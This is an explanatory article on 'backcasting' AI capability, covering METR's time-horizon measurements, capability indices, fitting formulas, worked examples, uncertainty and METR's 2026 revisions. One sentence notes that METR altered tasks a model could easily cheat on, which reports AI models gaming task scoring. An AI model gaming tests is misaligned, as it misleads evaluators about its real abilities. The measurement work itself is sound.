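# Backcasting AI capability progress: measuring past models on today's tasks

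## What is a backcast of AI capability?

A backcast of AI capability is a curve showing, for each past date, how much of a fixed set of present-day tasks the best measured model of that date could do. Researchers use backcasts to see how quickly AI has improved over several years. This is hard to measure because most AI tests are useful only for a short time.

Suppose somebody in 2026 lists five software tasks and wants to know how many of them the best model of March 2023 could have done. The tasks, with the time each takes a skilled person, are picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds), looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia (one minute), repairing a faulty input file for a molecular simulation (nine minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and making a program that replays financial trades run thirty times faster (eight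 hours). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives all five as examples, with these times.

The model is GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). So it would probably have managed the file names and the Wikipedia question and failed at the other three tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate is about twelve hours, which covers all five tasks. However, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and an estimate at the bottom of that range would not cover the eight-hour task.

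This estimate is a guess based on an average. In a proper backcast, researchers run GPT-4 and the models released before and after it on each of the tasks, then plot the results by release date.

"Backcast" is not a standard term. Most people who draw such curves call them trends or progress charts, or don't name them at all. For example, *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) includes a backcast of medical prediction models, though not under that name. A dashed step curve on its chart marks the best average score among the evaluated models of each year or earlier.

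### What goes into the curve

Four things go into a backcast: a task set, weights, models with dates, and measurements.

The task set is the collection of tasks the analyst uses to compare all the models. It has to stay fixed, since otherwise a higher score might only mean that the test was easier.

Weights determine how much each task counts, and more than one choice is valid. If the five tasks above count equally, GPT-4's two successes make up 40% of the total. If each task counts in proportion to the human time it takes, the same two successes make up about 0.2%, because the eight-hour task accounts for most of the time. Kwa and colleagues instead use weights to limit the influence of large families of similar tasks. They divide each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts twice as much as a lone task instead of four times as much.

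Analysts usually date each model by its release. Kwa and colleagues use the day the laboratory first announced the model publicly. A model from 2019 still belongs at 2019 on the chart, even if an analyst tests it in 2025.

Finally, the measurements are the scores, and the analyst has to specify exactly what system earned them. A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a file, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. A score on this kind of task therefore measures the model and scaffold together. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models in one common scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview.

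At each date, the curve shows the highest score among all the measured models released by then. Poleg, who keeps a public dashboard of METR's results, describes this as a running maximum. If four successive models score 20, 35, 30 and 50, the curve's values are 20, 35, 35 and 50. A model that scores below the previous best doesn't change the curve, so it can stay flat but never fall.

The top model on a given date is the best of those measured, but a better one may have existed that nobody tested. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. A backcast of public models may therefore noticeably understate what the laboratories could do at the time.

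People in the field speak more loosely of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their day. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which models academic studies of AI test, defines the frontier as the highest-scoring model that was publicly or commercially available on the date of each study. It also uses a "deployment" frontier, which excludes any model that costs more than ten times as much per unit of text as the cheapest basic model available. The first definition suits questions about what was possible, while the second is better for questions about what people could afford to use. The two definitions can give different models for the same date.

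### Time horizon and capability index

The share of a task list that a model can do is the simplest thing to plot, but it doesn't separate very weak models from each other, or very strong ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, explains this with the case of a single benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring method). Bad and terrible models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score close to 100%. The test separates models only when they score somewhere in the middle, and recent models have passed through that range very fast. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly argues that no one had built a benchmark with questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. Most of the well-known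 backcasts use one of two measures that avoid this problem.

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The "four minutes" for GPT-4 is a 50% time horizon. To estimate time horizons, METR combines sets of short and long tasks, times people on most of them, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for twelve hours or that it can do every job that takes a person twelve hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the same models.

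A capability index gives each model one score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared if other models' results link their tests, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared if they have played some of the same opponents. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, along with a slope for how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. It fits these values to reproduce the recorded scores as closely as possible. In its account of the method, Epoch AI combined results from around 40 benchmarks and about 200 models. The units are arbitrary, and *Frontier Lag* notes that Epoch fixed the scale by giving GPT-5,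 a model from August 2025, a score of 150.

A curve of the index over time is also a backcast, but a looser one than the five-task list, because the tasks come from a pool of benchmarks and no model has to be tested on all of them. The curve also relies on the assumption that a single number can represent what a model can do, which Epoch AI itself calls over-simplified.

### How a backcast differs from its neighbours

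Several other exercises have similar names or produce similar-looking charts. They are easiest to tell apart by what their makers knew and when they knew it. The table uses one example, the 50% time horizon of the best model in February 2026, which METR estimated at about twelve hours.

| Exercise | What somebody does | What they know of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backcast | In 2026, runs the models of 2023 to 2026 on one task set and plots the best result to date | All of it, including when choosing the tasks |
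| Forecast | In March 2023, writes down a time horizon for February 2026 and dates the note | Nothing |
| Backtest | In 2026, fits a trend only to models released by March 2023, extends it to February 2026 and compares the answer with twelve hours | The analyst knows it; the method should not |
| Hindcast | In 2026, takes a formula that turns computing power into time horizon, enters the computing power of each model from 2023 to 2026 and compares the output with the measurements | All of it; the formula may even have been tuned on it |
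| Backcasting in futures studies | In 2026, describes a desirable state of the world in 2046 and works out which steps lead there | There is no outcome yet, only a goal |
| Contemporaneous series | Every month from 2023 on, records how much of that month's work the current model completed | Nothing beyond the month in question |

People confuse backcasts with forecasts mainly because the two often appear on the same chart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes METR's 80% time horizons for ten GPT models, fits a straight line to them on a logarithmic scale, and extends the line to the end of 2030. The line summarises measurements up to November 2025, when the data end, and is a prediction after that. Kwa and colleagues similarly extend their trend to tasks that take a month of work, which it reaches between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Second Thoughts complained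 that many readers took their study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, though it offers little evidence on that question.

A backtest evaluates a forecasting method, whereas a backcast makes no prediction and so has no forecast error to report. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several candidate curves to past scores and compares how well each one predicts scores not used in the fitting. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) backtests a method in which AI judges compare a new model's answers with those of older reference models. It predicts the abilities of models from early 2026 on science tasks using only references and judges from late 2025. When the references came from early 2025 instead, the squared error rose from 0.25 to 0.47, and with references from 2023 it reached 10.39.

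The main weakness of backtests is that knowledge of the outcome leaks in. *FinForesight* (2026) tests AI systems as forecasters of financial markets, both on periods that their training data cover and on later ones. The systems scored higher on the older periods in 25 of 27 comparisons, which suggests that training on data from those periods helped them. Tighter control over what the systems could look up reduced the average gap between their scores on replayed weeks and their live scores by about 76%. A backcast includes hindsight by design, because the analyst chooses the tasks knowing what today's models can do.

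A hindcast runs a predictive model over a past period to see whether it reproduces what happened. Kwa and colleagues include a check of roughly this kind. They report that the trend from 2023 to 2025, measured without the set of very short tasks, also gives the right trend back to 2019. Some weather researchers already use "backcast" for something closer to a hindcast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), a backcast model is a neural network trained to step backwards in time, from the present state of a simplified atmosphere to an earlier one. Its output is an estimate of the past, whereas the points on a backcast of AI capability come from tests of the old models (or, in awkward cases, of close substitutes).

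In the oldest of these uses, "backcasting" is a way of planning energy policy. John Robinson, a Canadian scholar of energy and the environment, coined the term in 1982. The planner starts from a desirable future and works backwards to the decisions that would bring it about. *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for national environment and development problems, with scenarios 20 to 100 years ahead. Searches for "backcasting" today mostly return this literature, which is unrelated to measuring the capability of past AI models.

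Contemporaneous series are the hardest to distinguish from backcasts, since they also show AI success rates rising over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 for tasks of two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But the tasks also changed between March and October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the model did not improve.

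Anthropic publishes a series of the same type. It uses internal work records, such as Slack messages, to estimate how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. To turn this into a backcast, Anthropic would have to give August's work to February's model.

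The two kinds of curve can disagree widely. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents doing OpenAI's internal work reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts upward for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Time horizons that others infer from capability indices are 33 times as long. He concludes that the benchmark charts mislead about real work, and he may well be right. But the charts could still be right about how ability grows on their own tasks. A fixed task set allows a fair comparison between dates, though its tasks may not resemble anybody's job.

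### How fast, and who expected it

People who look at a backcast tend to ask how fast ability grew and whether anyone predicted it. The curve measures only the speed of growth.

A recent disclosure by OpenAI shows how easily the questions are confused. The company published its past models' scores on perplexity, which measures how well they predict held-out text and code (lower is better). This is similar to a backcast, except that the models predict text instead of completing tasks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of the score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, stressed that it had not been obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing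 writer on the dangers of AI, went further in a reply quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. He may be right, but confirming it would require going through what people wrote before the models existed, because the scores don't show what anyone predicted.

The same goes for surprise at the pace. When METR reported in 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, thezvi was not surprised, but noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They were all looking at the same estimate but had expected different things beforehand, and only dated statements can provide evidence of those expectations.

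## How is a backcast computed?

For a set of n tasks, the value of a backcast at date t is

B(t) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where w₁ is the weight of the first task and p₁ is the probability that the best measured model at t succeeds at it. The weights add up to 1, so the result lies between 0 and 100%. Since the tasks and weights stay fixed, the value changes only when a new model takes the lead.

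The backcast for each date uses the success probabilities of a single model, the one with the best overall score. For example, with two equally weighted tasks, model A might complete the first 90% of the time and the second 30%, while model B completes them 40% and 70% of the time. A averages 60% and B averages 55%, so the curve is at 60%. Using A for the first task and B for the second would give 80%. That is also reasonable to measure, but it describes a combination of models, and it can rise when a company releases a model that is good at some tasks but worse overall.

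The analyst chooses the weights but has to find out the probabilities, either by running the old models on the tasks or by predicting how they would have done.

### The direct route: running the old models

The most direct method is to run every model on every task several times and count the successes. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. More than half of their tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. The average success rate on HCAST was 0% for GPT-3, 1% for GPT-3.5, 23% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% for OpenAI's o3. Plotting these rates against the models' release dates gives a simple backcast.

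The results depend on what counts as success. Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, and Kwa and colleagues count a score as a pass if it meets a threshold that represents human performance. When they kept the partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overstates what recent models can do, because averaging a score of one half is easier than matching human performance half of the time.

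Running an old model directly also assumes that its results today show what it could do when it was new. A complete set of runs isn't possible for the oldest models. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work with METR's scaffold. Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all the longer tasks because they reasoned that the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero on them. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested the closest available models and plotted the results at the originals' release dates.

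Computing a backcast also takes a lot of work, because evaluators must run every old model on each new task. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

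### The indirect route: predicting from difficulty

In the indirect route, the analyst measures each model once, on whatever tasks it has already attempted, and summarises the results in a single number. The model's chance on any other task then follows from that number and the task's difficulty. With time horizons, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h/d)))

where h is the model's 50% time horizon, d is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. Much shorter tasks push p towards 100% and much longer ones towards zero.

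The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testing uses to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Kwa and colleagues simplify it by setting each task's difficulty in advance to the logarithm of the time a person takes to complete it, so their measure of ability comes out in minutes. A capability index uses the same curve without the human times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces log₂(h/d) with the difference between capability and difficulty.

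This saves a great deal of testing, but it works only if one number per model and one per task are enough. They are enough for a rough picture. In Kwa and colleagues' data, human time accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in average success between tasks. They are less reliable for the details.

One of their own experiments shows that the time a task takes people can be a misleading guide to its difficulty for AI. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of reports. When the researchers gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer, people needed 53 minutes instead of 24. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%, although by the logistic curve it should have fallen. The original question had used a slightly different name for the report, and o1 often searched for that name, found nothing and guessed.

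Such quirks don't fully average out across models. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success on each task with the success predicted from the task's length, and found that the differences had a correlation of 0.38 between models. So some tasks are harder for many models than their length suggests.

Difficulty may also not rise linearly with the log of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results with a flexible curve instead of a straight line and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it takes to get from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

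One remedy is to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solve it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) does this, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time. The two match well, with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be perfect). An analyst can then estimate how long a human would take on tasks that nobody has timed. However, several models must have attempted the task, and at least one must have solved it. For a set of cybersecurity challenges, Liu and colleagues dropped every task that no model solved, because its estimated difficulty would have been unreliable.

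Predicting results from a single capability score per model is less reliable when companies train for different things. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their capability scores predict, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. If the best measured model changes from a Gemini to a Claude, a prediction based on capability scores could miss a real jump in coding or show progress with images that didn't happen.

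METR fits a separate b for each model, but the data may not support that much detail. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) reports that a single shared b better predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same with their own tests.

Analysts can't carry b over from one kind of task to another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary occupations. Making one of these tasks ten times longer lowers the acceptance rate from 60% to only about 53%. With a b of 0.6, which fits METR's software tasks, the same change would lower it to about 17%. In roughly half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of length. For tasks like these, an analyst would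 learn little about the models' chances of success from task length and would do better to run the models on the tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose today's task set has five equally weighted tasks that take a skilled person 4, 15, 60, 240 and 960 minutes. The horizons are those METR published in January 2026: 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. (METR has since lowered some of the recent ones.)

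The value of b follows from METR's finding that 80% horizons are roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, then 0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂ 5)). So exp(−b · log₂ 5) = 1/4, and b = ln 4 / log₂ 5, or about 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 240-minute task, the ratio h/d is 60/240, or 1/4, and its base-2 logarithm is −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32, the probability is 1/(1 + 3.32), or 23%. The same steps for the other tasks give the second row of the table. Its five probabilities add up to 2.50 tasks out of five, or 50%.

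| Model | 50% horizon | 4 min | 15 min | 60 min | 240 min | 960 min | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 47% | 22% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 91% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 97% | 91% | 75% | 48% | 21% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 98% | 93% | 81% | 56% | 28% | 71% |

The horizon grew about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the share of the set grew a little more than fourfold. Each doubling of the horizon adds 8 or 9 percentage points. The increase is regular because each task is about four times as long as the one before. A list of mostly short or mostly long tasks would give a different curve from the same four horizons.

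The result is also sensitive to b. In METR's March 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a b of about 0.4. If b were 0.4 for every model in the table, GPT-4's share would rise to 21% and Claude Opus 4.5's would fall to 68%, so the backcast would show less progress with the same horizons. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which refits the data with a different statistical model, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

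These percentages are averages over many tasks of the same length, so results on five particular tasks could be quite different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Those lengths are close to GPT-5's horizon in an earlier estimate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet either always succeeded or always failed at each task, and the outcomes were independent across tasks, its actual success rate on a given five-task list would have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points around the predicted 50%. The indirect route is therefore much safer for a list of two hundred tasks than for one of five.

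### From points to a curve

The example gives four points, but a backcast also needs values for the dates between them. The strict method is to use the running maximum, which carries the highest score so far forward until a newer model beats it. The curve therefore stays at 16% from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, then jumps to 50%.

An analyst can also interpolate by joining the records with straight lines. In early March 2024, halfway between those two releases, the interpolated curve stands at 33%, though none of the four models could do 33% of the tasks at that point. Interpolation is a reasonable guess about gradual progress inside the laboratories, but it overstates what publicly available models could do. METR measured several other models from those two years, and adding them would bring the two versions of the curve closer together.

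Epoch AI prepares its data as daily series in both of these ways, and in two other ways that use only release dates. One keeps only the models that set a record when they came out. The other includes every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The choice matters most for estimates of acceleration, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Liu and colleagues instead choose the best model released in each two-month window. Their curve can fall when a window contains only weak releases, even if a better, older model is still available.

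Most published charts add a straight line through the points, on a logarithmic scale if they show time horizons. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. The logistic curve does not build in the exponential growth because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the release dates are used only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them.

### How uncertain is the result?

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample from their tasks, in which some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and redo the whole calculation. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. METR resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the time horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, also resamples the benchmarks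 and the human solving times.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 170 to 729 minutes. With b held at 0.6, that translates to 63% to 80% of the five-task set. GPT-4's interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes translates to 10% to 23%. The shares look steadier than the horizons because doubling or halving the horizon changes the share by less than 10 percentage points.

Much of this error is common to all the models, because a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon. Their interval for the doubling time is about 19% either way. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, puts the usual error for a single model at about a factor of two in each direction. According to the note, it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

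Whether to resample the tasks depends on the question. If the question is how many of these exact 228 tasks GPT-4 can do, the list is fixed, and with the direct route only the variation between runs matters. If the tasks represent software work in general, the choice of tasks also adds uncertainty, and METR believes it is the largest source.

Resampling models addresses a different risk, that the trend may depend on a few releases. In the worked example, leaving out GPT-5 would keep the curve at 50% instead of 66% from August to November 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, resamples METR's models 10,000 times and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The study notes that this range leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. The range also leaves out models without a published horizon, which include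 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 according to METR's tracker.

Neither kind of resampling reveals whether the logistic curve has the right shape. Every round fits the same type of curve, so an error caused by the wrong shape would affect them all. METR's March note illustrates such an error by changing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

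This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but real models occasionally fail at them. The fit flattens the curve to allow for these failures, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The set has few long tasks to constrain the curve at that end. When the author tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives gave lower 50% horizons than the standard method.

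Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. Correcting for this noise might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The table's 960-minute (16-hour) column is therefore the least reliable, and METR considers its horizon measurements unreliable beyond that length.

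Testing the curve on tasks left out of the fit shows its error. METR removes one task family at a time, fits the curve to a model's other results and checks its predictions for the missing family. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test with the data split into five parts, and found that their bent curve predicted success better overall than the standard straight one. Anyone using the indirect route can run a version of this check on an old model that is still available, by predicting what share of the new task set it will complete, running it on those tasks and publishing the difference between the predicted and actual shares along with the curve.

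## What did METR find when it measured old models on new tasks?

METR found that the length of the software tasks that the best measured model could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The result comes from the best-known backcast of AI capability, a study that Kwa and colleagues released in March 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. METR has since changed the tasks and corrected the calculation, and each change altered the results for models that were already years old.

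### Tasks short enough for GPT-2

Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks of a minute or longer, and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. Only two of the models were from 2023, so this estimate was very uncertain, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. Older models would have extended the period covered, but those from 2020 and 2022 failed almost every task, so the researchers wrote some much easier tasks.

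The finished set has 170 tasks. HCAST supplies 97, which cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Seven more come from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems such as turning GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. METR rates each of these seven at eight hours of human work. The other 66 are new tasks that METR calls software atomic actions, or SWAA, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

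METR wrote the short tasks without looking at any model's answers, which keeps the tasks from favouring one model's quirks. It did, however, aim for lengths that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could partly manage. It wrote 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one human tester had failed.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors with an average of about five years of experience did the longer tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. METR staff did the short tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, which can be longer than the task. METR had no usable human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

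People failed 272 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR leaves failures out and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Noise in the task lengths, however, inflates the longest horizons, because the tasks rated longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, so the two errors may partly cancel.

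Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the human contractors, whose 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, OpenAI's o3 had already overtaken them, at 110 minutes. The researchers think the human figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task.

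### Which old models took which tasks

All three points before 2023 involve an assumption or a substitute. The table shows the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report for six of the models on each part of the task set.

| Model on the chart | Model METR ran | SWAA (1–30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute–30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-2 | 40% | assumed 0% | assumed 0% |
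| GPT-3 (2020) | davinci-002 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 (2025) | o3 | no result | 65% | 40% |

The substitutes are justified by OpenAI's advertising that they perform as well as the originals. This is plausible, but METR could not check it against the originals. Assuming zeros for GPT-2 is safer, and removing them barely changes any of the results.

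GPT-2 and o3 have no measured task in common. Comparing them depends on the models in between, which took both the short and the long tasks, and on the assumption that a three-second question and an eight-hour project belong on the same scale, measured by how long they take a human.

The horizons of the early models are also rough estimates. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and the fitted curve doesn't account for this. According to Kwa and colleagues, the omission affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and makes no meaningful difference to the overall results. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original figures, lists GPT-3.5's horizon as 36 seconds. The longest SWAA task is 30 seconds and the shortest HCAST task is one minute, so that estimate comes from a curve drawn across a gap in the tasks.

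A lead author of the study argues in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure that none of this matters much for the trend, because the slope is "pretty similar" whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. This is roughly right. If we use only GPT-2 and o3, the doubling time is 6.7 months with a GPT-2 horizon of three seconds and 5.4 months with a horizon of half a second. Including the other models in the fit would make the difference smaller.

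### The seven-month doubling time

GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds and o3's is about 110 minutes. A straight line through the 12 best measured models, on a logarithmic scale, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The line fits very well, with an R² of at least 0.96. Kwa and colleagues also tried a constant yearly increase and a hyperbola, but both fitted poorly.

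Even so, o3 is clearly above the line (p = 0.006), and the researchers became more open to the idea that progress had sped up. The first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that growth from 2023 to 2025, measured without the SWAA tasks, was within 11% of growth since 2019. The later version, which includes o3, reports that recent growth was about 20% faster, though still within the margin of error.

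### How the past changed in January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, is a new vintage (dated edition) of the time-horizon data. It gives different horizons for the same models, and METR published the old and new estimates side by side. All figures below are in minutes.

| Model | Original 50% horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
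| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change relative to its confidence interval. But estimates fell for the old models and rose for the new ones, so the measured progress grew a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's in the original data and about 91 times as long in the new data.

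In the original figures, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon more than 50% longer than the March version's. In the new figures, the two horizons are practically equal, so a reader would conclude that OpenAI's updates that year did not improve performance on this kind of task.

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. That left 102 of the new set's 228 tasks unchanged. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it says is natural when a task set grows without rigid selection criteria.

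METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation system from the UK's AI Security Institute. To check whether the move affected results, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons in both systems. METR concludes that the move explains relatively little of the revision.

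Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, though METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The intervals describe how much the results might vary with an entirely new sample of tasks, but the two task sets overlap heavily.

### A correction without any new tests

METR's time horizon estimates for past models changed again in March 2026, although METR had not rerun any models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the code that fitted the success curves. The code included regularisation, a penalty that in this case made every curve's slope gentler.

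The penalty made the fitted curves gentler, which distorted the horizons of strong and weak models in opposite directions. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so a gentler curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of them, so a gentler curve tends to reach 50% at a shorter length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

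The correction narrows the gap between old and new models, so it undoes a little of the January revision's effect. It also makes the figures in the table above out of date, but they are still the right ones for comparing the two task sets because the mistake affected both.

### One curve, three doubling times

The doubling time depends much more on the starting date than on the vintage. METR gives these figures:

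| Models released | Original task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
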